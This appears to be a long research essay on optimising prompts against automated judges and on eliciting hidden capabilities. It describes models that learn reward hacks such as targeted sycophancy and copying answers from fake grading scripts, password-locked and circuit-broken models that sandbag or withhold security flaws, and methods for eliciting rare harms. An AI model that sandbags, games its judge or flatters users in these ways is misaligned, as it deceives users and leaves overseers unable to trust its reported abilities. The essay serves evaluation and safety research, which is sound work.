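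One prompt for Targeted Sycophancy told the model to use the notes to classify each user as a sceptic or a believer, then dispute a sceptic's suspicions and confirm a believer's. The trained models only sometimes acknowledged in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user's claims, and very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

The environments were chosen partly because a model can exploit them without reasoning about it in writing, so the advantage over chain of thought may be smaller elsewhere. The two kinds of text also have different roles, because a new strategy under GEPA has to come from something in the prompt, whereas reinforcement learning can store the strategy in the weights.

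Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the instructions that described the exploit from the optimised prompts. The exploitable reward generally fell, the true reward rose, and the prompted model exploited the reward less often. The prompts therefore contained useful instructions as well as harmful ones, and deleting only the harmful ones kept some of the real gain.

The approach failed in several ways. In two of the three environments, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Showing transcripts from a trained model to GEPA closed only part of this gap. The optimisation also did not favour prompts that described an exploit the model already used. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often left out the self-criticism even before optimisation, so the researchers had to strengthen the request for it before they could test the method.

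Deleting the main description of an exploit sometimes made the exploit less frequent but did not eliminate it, because a remaining instruction still caused it. One such instruction, "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", made the model more likely to copy a wrong answer from a hint written as a fake grading script. Another, which told the model to use words such as "Quantum" and "RFID", tended to make it support users' delusions.

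Wahi's vocabulary case has a related weakness. The preamble was visible, but it would look like an ordinary style rule to a reviewer who didn't know which words raised the judge's score.

### Checking the selected outputs

The most direct remedy is to have people label outputs from the prompt that the search returns. In the quotation example, five outputs from the returned prompt have a 1.3% chance of containing no judge error, compared with 36% for twenty outputs from the starting prompt. A few labels can therefore expose a large error if they come from the returned prompt, though they don't tell the developer which other prompt to use. In prompt optimisation, only individual cases support this remedy. In Wahi's system, a person noticed the placeholder rubric, and a separate measure of precision showed that the new vocabulary had not improved the model's work.

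A second judge is cheaper than human labels and helps if its errors differ from the first judge's. If two judges each err independently on a random 5% of ordinary outputs, both err on only 0.25%. However, a search that needs a pass from both judges is rewarded for finding outputs that both wrongly pass. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found a similar problem when training weights, where penalties from a monitor prevented the exploits it detected but the model still learned the ones it missed. Independence is also an optimistic assumption because, as Wahi points out, several judges may share a preference for long answers or familiar phrases.

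A second judge is therefore safer as a final check outside the search than as part of the score. It should also evaluate the outputs, because a prompt's effects are hard to predict from its text. Wahi's automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 prompt changes. A language-model reviewer had approved six of these, but they lowered performance when tested. One reduced the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

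### Limiting the optimisation

The distance bounds derived earlier limit how much the gap can grow, but they don't ensure that a limited search finds a better prompt than an unlimited one stopped early. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, the gold score at any given KL was no higher than without it. They found that the penalty had much the same effect as early stopping, but caution that this may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also reached a far higher KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so a limit chosen for one method may be wrong for the other. These tests changed weights or selected outputs, so they are weak evidence about what limit would suit a prompt search.

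A limit on behavioural distance could work in the quotation example. If we count only the proportions of the three kinds of output, the KL from the starting prompt is 1.20 for the quotation prompt and 0.06 for "Check each step". The full KL may be higher, since it includes every other change in the text. A harmless change of format could therefore exceed a limit strict enough to exclude the quotation prompt. Wahi's system instead limits each round to two instruction edits and one new example, but one edit is enough to add a misleading preamble.

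Early stopping has a different problem. The judge's score can keep rising after J has started to fall, so someone has to measure J independently to know when to stop. Khalaf and colleagues' method for tuning output selection, as Wahi describes it, relies on an independent reward for this reason. In prompt search, there may also be no gradual decline to detect, because a single rewrite can change nearly every output.

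### Envelope sampling

Another option is to correct the judge before the final optimisation. Labels on ordinary outputs may miss the errors that matter, for the reason that Bloom's 40 transcripts might. The envelope sampling method of Dandapanthula and colleagues looks for these errors where optimisation would lead:

1. Optimise the model against the current judge.
2. Sample outputs from the optimised model, giving extra weight to those it produces rarely.
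3. Have experts label the sample, and use the labels to revise the judge.
4. Optimise the original model against the revised judge.

If the optimised model produces an output with probability q, its weight before rescaling is

q / (q + (1 − q)e^(−βσ)),

where β is the strength of the optimisation and σ is the amount by which the judge may have underrated the output. This is the probability that the output would reach if its score rose by σ. With β = 4 and σ = 1, outputs with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 get weights of 0.98 and 0.36. The first is 50 times as likely under the optimised model but less than three times as likely to enter the sample. The extra weight matters when the judge overrates several kinds of bad output by different amounts, because samples from the optimised model would mostly contain the most overrated kind.

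Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs such as blood pressure. They revised the judge's rubric using eight labelled notes, then trained the model against it. With notes from the original model, the sample had about an 88% chance of containing no note with three or more invented vital signs. The results after 128 training updates were:

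| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge revised with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge revised with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented most of the harm, but quality was barely higher than before training. The reference scores and labels came from a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, not physicians, so the result depends on how well that model judges notes.

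A second experiment used 58 trivia questions with an exact answer key. The user expressed belief in a wrong answer before the model answered, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising against this judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. With 256 labels on ordinary outputs, the error rate after optimisation was still above 33%, because 97% of those labels were on correct answers. With 256 envelope labels, it was 2.1%.

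The clinical experiment changed the model's weights, and the trivia experiment calculated the optimised probabilities directly, so neither tested a prompt search. The theory also assumes that optimisation can reweight individual outputs freely, which a prompt can't do. We could still adapt the procedure by searching once against the current judge, labelling outputs from a varied set of high-scoring prompts, revising the judge and searching again. The new search may find different errors in the judge, so outputs from the prompt it returns would need labelling too. *PromptOps* (2026) makes a similar case for judges in deployed systems. Their agreement with people can decline as users and outputs change, and the paper found that repeated recalibration can restore it.

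## What an optimised prompt shows about the model

Suppose that a search returns a prompt, and that people read fresh outputs from it and confirm that most of them show the behaviour. What follows about the model depends on which of three claims the evaluator wants to make:

1. Some allowed prompt produces the behaviour, meaning that J(z) is high for at least one z.
2. The model has the ability, so the prompt draws on something that was already there.
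3. The model would show the behaviour in ordinary use, meaning that J is high on average over the prompts that users actually write.

A confirmed success proves the first claim, that some prompt elicits the behaviour, because the optimised prompt is an example. It is much weaker evidence about how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. If the prompt has a J of 0.9 but makes up one in a billion user prompts, we learn only that the ordinary rate is at least 9 in 10 billion. For a string of unrelated tokens that nobody would type, this minimum is practically zero.

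A failed search leaves all three claims open. The search tests only a tiny fraction of the allowed prompts, and a better one may be among the rest. The model may have an ability that only an untested prompt brings out. The behaviour may even be common in ordinary use, for example if the search stayed close to an English starting prompt and the behaviour appears when users write in another language.

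Ordinary testing can rule out only the third claim, and only up to a margin. If 3,000 conversations drawn at random from real use contain no instance of the behaviour, the rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, though a rate of 0.1% would still mean 100,000 instances in 100 million conversations. Such a sample cannot rule out the other two claims, because they depend on the best prompt rather than the typical one.

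The second claim needs a rule about which prompts count. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) propose an informal one in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs that represent the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits that capability under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. For translating French words, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not. They add that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, since a prompt that elicits it may exist but be hard to find.

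### The objection from unrestricted prompts

If a search can change the prompt freely enough, it can make any model output almost anything. Showing that such a search can elicit a particular behaviour therefore tells us nothing specific about the model.

People who make this objection sometimes cite an estimate that an attacker who controls the embedding vector at one position can fix about 124 output tokens with a 50% success rate. The figure probably comes from *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023), which gives two estimates for Pythia-1.4B, 119 and 128. Fort chose a random context and a random string of target tokens, then used gradient descent to change the vectors at the start of the context. An attempt succeeded if greedy decoding reproduced the whole target. Each estimate is the target length per vector changed at which half the attempts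 succeeded.

Across the eight models Fort tested, the number ranged from 24 for the smallest Pythia model to 128 for Pythia-1.4B, and was 105 for the larger Pythia-2.8B. But the targets were random tokens, which no model has any tendency to produce, so the trained vector must have supplied the information.

One vector in Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. Choosing one token from the vocabulary of 50,304 takes 15.6 bits, so choosing 128 output tokens takes about 2,000 bits. The search therefore needs about 16 bits in the vector for every bit it fixes in the output.

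Fort also trained single vectors to produce a different target in each of up to eight contexts. The total number of tokens a vector could determine stayed roughly the same as the number of contexts grew. A soft prompt can therefore store different answers for different inputs, which matters when the behaviour being elicited is answering questions correctly.

Hard prompts give far less control. On the smallest Pythia model, a search that tried every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn needed about eight input tokens for every output token. A better search might need fewer, but by the earlier counting argument, a prompt that forces an arbitrary text must usually be at least about as long as the text.

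This limit gives little reassurance about most behaviours that evaluators look for, because many different outputs count as the behaviour and the model already produces some of them occasionally. Singling out a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 outputs takes log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, which is less than the information in one token. A very short prompt could therefore be enough to make such a behaviour common.

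### Controls on the search

One reply is to allow only fluent prompts, using a penalty or threshold like those described earlier, so that the result is at least something a person might write. Another is to test the prompt on inputs that the search never used. Comparing the prompt's length with the amount of information in the behaviour shows how much each control achieves.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions with four options each, in random order, and the search finds a prompt under which it gets 70% right. If the model has no relevant ability, then under any one prompt it gets each question right with probability ¼. By a standard inequality (the Chernoff bound), the probability of 70% or more is at most 2 to the power −200D, where

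D = 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.25) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.75) = 0.643.

This is 2⁻¹²⁹, so the score amounts to 129 bits of evidence against guessing. However, the search could choose among many prompts. As in the earlier bound on inflated scores, we allow for this by subtracting the prompt's description length, here measured in bits:

| Prompt and test | Description length | Limit on the chance of a lucky 70% |
|---|---|---|
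| One trained vector of 2,048 numbers, scored on the search questions | 32,768 bits | None |
| 20 arbitrary tokens, scored on the search questions | 312 bits | None |
| Fluent text to which a language model gives a probability of e⁻⁴⁰, scored on the search questions | 58 bits | 2⁻⁷¹ |
| Any of these, scored on 200 new questions | 0 bits | 2⁻¹²⁹ |

The correct answers contain only 400 bits, about a fifth of what Fort fixed with one vector, so a soft prompt's high score on the questions used to find it is no evidence of ability. Twenty arbitrary tokens also allow too many possible prompts to rule out a score of 70% by luck here, but with 500 questions the probability of such a score would be at most 0.2%. Requiring fluent text solves the problem in this example, and testing on new questions solves it for every kind of prompt.

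Testing a prompt on new questions does not rule out that the prompt teaches the model the task. "Multiply by 1.8 and add 32" is short and fluent, and it tells a model how to answer any number of new questions about converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Because one short rule covers them all, information counts can't distinguish this prompt from one that brings out existing knowledge. Someone has to read the prompt and decide whether it is reasonable in Greenblatt's sense.

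The last control is to run the same search, with the same budget, on a model that lacks the ability. If the score rises just as much on that model, the search probably created the result. This can happen even without training, as we saw earlier when a soft prefix made an untrained transformer predict coin flips well. Fort tested only trained models, which leaves open how much of the control over their output depends on training. An untrained language model can also fail to reveal that the search created the result, because it can't follow even a prompt that spells out the method. A better comparison is a trained model that follows instructions well but is known to lack the specific ability.

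Excluding jailbreaks is harder, because no one doubts that the model can write the harmful text. One proposal is to look at what the model does after its first bad output. A model that soon returns to normal is less worrying than one that keeps producing bad outputs, as it would if it were carrying out a plan. But a strong jailbreak might start such a run in a model that would never begin one otherwise. The definition probably also has to exclude inputs designed to cause harm, which limits it to ordinary use.

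### Models with a known hidden ability

To find out how often elicitation misses an ability, researchers need models that they know have the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by password-locking, which means training a model to imitate a strong model when a password appears in the prompt and a much weaker one when it doesn't. The password contains no information about the task, so good performance with it shows that the model has the ability. They then tried to recover that performance without the password.

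The experiments mainly tested fine-tuning. On code and mathematics, training on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a worked solution. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others. When the evaluator could grade answers but had no correct ones to train on, reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance on some tasks, but it worked badly when the locked model almost never got an answer right, a problem that prompt searches also face.

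These experiments show little about prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their models resist jailbreaks, and they describe the models as a poor fit for testing prompt-based methods.

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a harder test for *The Elicitation Game* by combining password-locking with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal activations are disrupted when it starts to produce a chosen kind of output. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, summarise the result: on code generation, the model resisted prompting but not fine-tuning.

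Prompting did better in a later experiment on both types of model. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, measured accuracy without the password after four treatments. One was prefilling, where the evaluator writes the first words of the model's answer. The others were five worked examples in the prompt, fine-tuning with LoRA, and fine-tuning all the weights:

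| Model | Prefilled answer | Five examples | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.0% | 57.8% | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| Password-locked, instruction-tuned | 50.3% | 51.4% | 21.5% | 17.8% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 60.8% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 25.4% | 28.1% | 34.0% | 29.4% |

On the password-locked models, both kinds of prompting beat both kinds of fine-tuning, contrary to what most people would expect from the earlier work. The number of demonstrations may explain this. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on a small set and used multiple-choice benchmarks, for which Greenblatt's models needed hundreds of examples. Niyigaba's fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs, by about 17 points for the password-locked base model.

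An evaluator who tried only one kind of prompt could have missed much of a model's ability. On the circuit-broken base model, five examples gave 26.8%, while a prefilled answer gave 60.8%. The same study also tested models that had only been told to underperform. Five examples raised Qwen3-32B from 27.3% to 73.0% on MMLU, above the 63.6% from full fine-tuning. On Llama-3.3-70B, they raised accuracy only from 16.5% to 20.0%, still below random guessing, whereas LoRA reached 74.5%.

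None of these treatments is an optimised prompt search, and a search might have recovered more. Finke and colleagues came closer to one. Their models look for security flaws in code but withhold the flaws that a weaker reviewer would probably miss. A second model then questions the first for up to ten rounds, trying to make it disclose them. The table gives the share of these harder flaws that each model reported:

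| Model | Plain request | One solved example | Ten rounds of questioning | Brief training on a weaker model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without suppression | 71.2% | 81.0% | 76.5% | 23.5% |
| Password-locked | 0.7% | 13.7% | 39.2% | 61.4% |
| Trained to resist elicitation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.8% |

The ten rounds of questioning recovered about half of what the original model outputs. Training the password-locked model on the weaker model's answers recovered more, even though most of those answers were wrong. The same training made the original model much worse.

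The resistant model shows most clearly that a failed search does not prove an ability is absent. No prompting method got it to report any of the harder flaws, yet it identified them in its hidden reasoning, which the questioner could not see, about as often as the original model did. Zero successes on 51 test items implies, with 95% confidence, that this questioning procedure works on fewer than 5.7% of such flaws, but it does not limit what another prompt could recover. Fine-tuning on unrelated chat data eventually undid the suppression, and the model reported 40% of the harder flaws after 512 steps.

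Finke and colleagues trained the model against several of the methods they later tested, including the questioning, so the result comes from a deliberately hard case. Nobody knows whether it would be easier or harder to elicit full performance from a model that underperforms strategically without having been trained to.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

In all these experiments the evaluators knew that the model was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic, tests the more realistic situation in which evaluators don't know this. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. In a game between two teams, the red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B unless they received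 a password. Cedar underperformed on most tasks and Oak only on a hacking task. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion.

The blue team had 160 hours of work to identify the underperforming models without training them. It read transcripts, measured internal activations and tried a range of prompts, including worked examples and 16 other system prompts. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and said it was confident that only Cedar should be deployed.

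Prompting was the main reason for these mistakes. The team expected prompts to raise the score of a model that was holding back much more than the score of one that was doing its best. But the prompts raised Cedar's scores less than those of Yew, which was a copy of the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. Even unrelated text, such as Bible verses, sometimes raised a harmless model's score. The team had another copy of the small model that they knew was harmless, but comparing against it did not help much because different models respond to different prompts. A control of this kind is therefore more convincing if it includes several models that lack the ability.

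In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune. It trained models on one correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model, and looked for a large improvement. This exposed Cedar, and the team ended with two correct classifications out of five. It ran out of time to train Yew or to try the method on the hacking task. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that the method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking task by 35 percentage points. They conclude that training on one demonstration fully recovered the performance of both underperforming models, whereas prompting was unreliable.

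Fine-tuning raised other scores as well, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. One harmless model gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Oak gained 35 points from fine-tuning but only 13 from the password, so over half of the improvement probably did not come from the hidden ability. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after training because the opponent always plays the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. Some of the measured gains may also be luck, since the team trained for many rounds and kept the round that scored best on the evaluation.

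This ambiguity may not matter much for a safety decision. A developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could become after a little training can use the higher score whether or not the model deliberately underperformed. The ambiguity does matter to anyone who wants to establish that the underperformance was deliberate. Taylor and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the evaluation task to remove possible underperformance, but caution that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals.

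### Rare behaviour in realistic conversations

To support the claim about ordinary use, a developer needs realistic conversations and outputs that the unmodified model could plausibly produce. Gupta and colleagues' tool, Bloom, generates such conversations but often misses rare behaviours because it doesn't adapt the conversations to the model. BLOOM-WILT (2026) adds optimisation in two places while trying to keep both sides of the conversation natural.

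On the input side, the model that plays the user makes several attempts at each scenario. It sees some of its earlier attempts with their scores and changes its strategy, much like the proposer in a prompt search. On the output side, BLOOM-WILT changes how the studied model chooses each token:

1. It computes the model's ordinary probabilities for the next token.
2. It computes a second set from the same model, this time with an added instruction to show the behaviour and a short opening phrase that discourages refusal.
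3. It combines the two sets, with one number controlling the weight of the second.
4. It excludes every token whose ordinary probability is below a fixed minimum, then samples from the rest.

Suppose three tokens ordinarily have probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 under the added instruction. If we take the geometric mean of each token's two probabilities and rescale the results to sum to 1, we get 0.26, 0.71 and 0.03. The second token becomes the most likely because it is plausible in both cases, while the third remains rare.

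The tests covered four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and eight behaviours, such as giving dangerous medical advice and reinforcing delusions. BLOOM-WILT beat Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations. The results for encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, over 100 scenarios, show which part helped most. The behaviour score is a judge's average rating from 0 to 10, rescaled to a percentage:

| Method | Behaviour score | Average token probability in the unmodified model |
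|---|---|---|
| Bloom, one attempt per scenario | 23.5% | 50.4% |
| Bloom, best of several attempts | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| Revised inputs only | 66.2% | 51.4% |
| Reweighted outputs only | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| Both | 100.0% | 56.0% |

Almost all of the effect came from reweighting the outputs. The method therefore provides more evidence about what the model can be made to write one plausible token at a time than about which inputs lead it to misbehave.

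A score of 100% here does not estimate how often the model encourages self-harm. BLOOM-WILT measures how strongly the selected replies show the behaviour and how probable their tokens are in the unmodified model. The ordinary frequency is the average of J, the unmodified model's success rate under a given prompt, over the prompts that people really write. A prompt search looks for a third quantity, the highest J that any prompt achieves.

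A reply can have ordinary token probabilities and still be very rare. Suppose every reply has 100 tokens, and a harmful reply requires an unlikely token at three positions, each with a probability of 0.02. All the other tokens have a probability of 0.4. The average token probability is then 0.39 for a harmful reply and 0.42 for a reply with the likely token at all three positions, so the two look almost equally natural. But the unmodified model produces all three unlikely tokens in only 0.02³ of its replies, or 8 in a million.

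In principle, we could estimate the frequency from the reweighted replies by importance sampling, as described earlier. The estimate would miss every harmful reply that contains an excluded token, and it would apply only to the inputs tested. Those inputs are scenarios that another model invented, and some are contrived enough that a capable model might recognise them as tests.

BLOOM-WILT's replies are more useful as examples to read, train against or test a monitor with than as evidence of how often the behaviour occurs. To estimate that frequency directly, a developer has to sample the unmodified model on inputs from ordinary use. If the rate is 8 in a million, the developer needs about 375,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.
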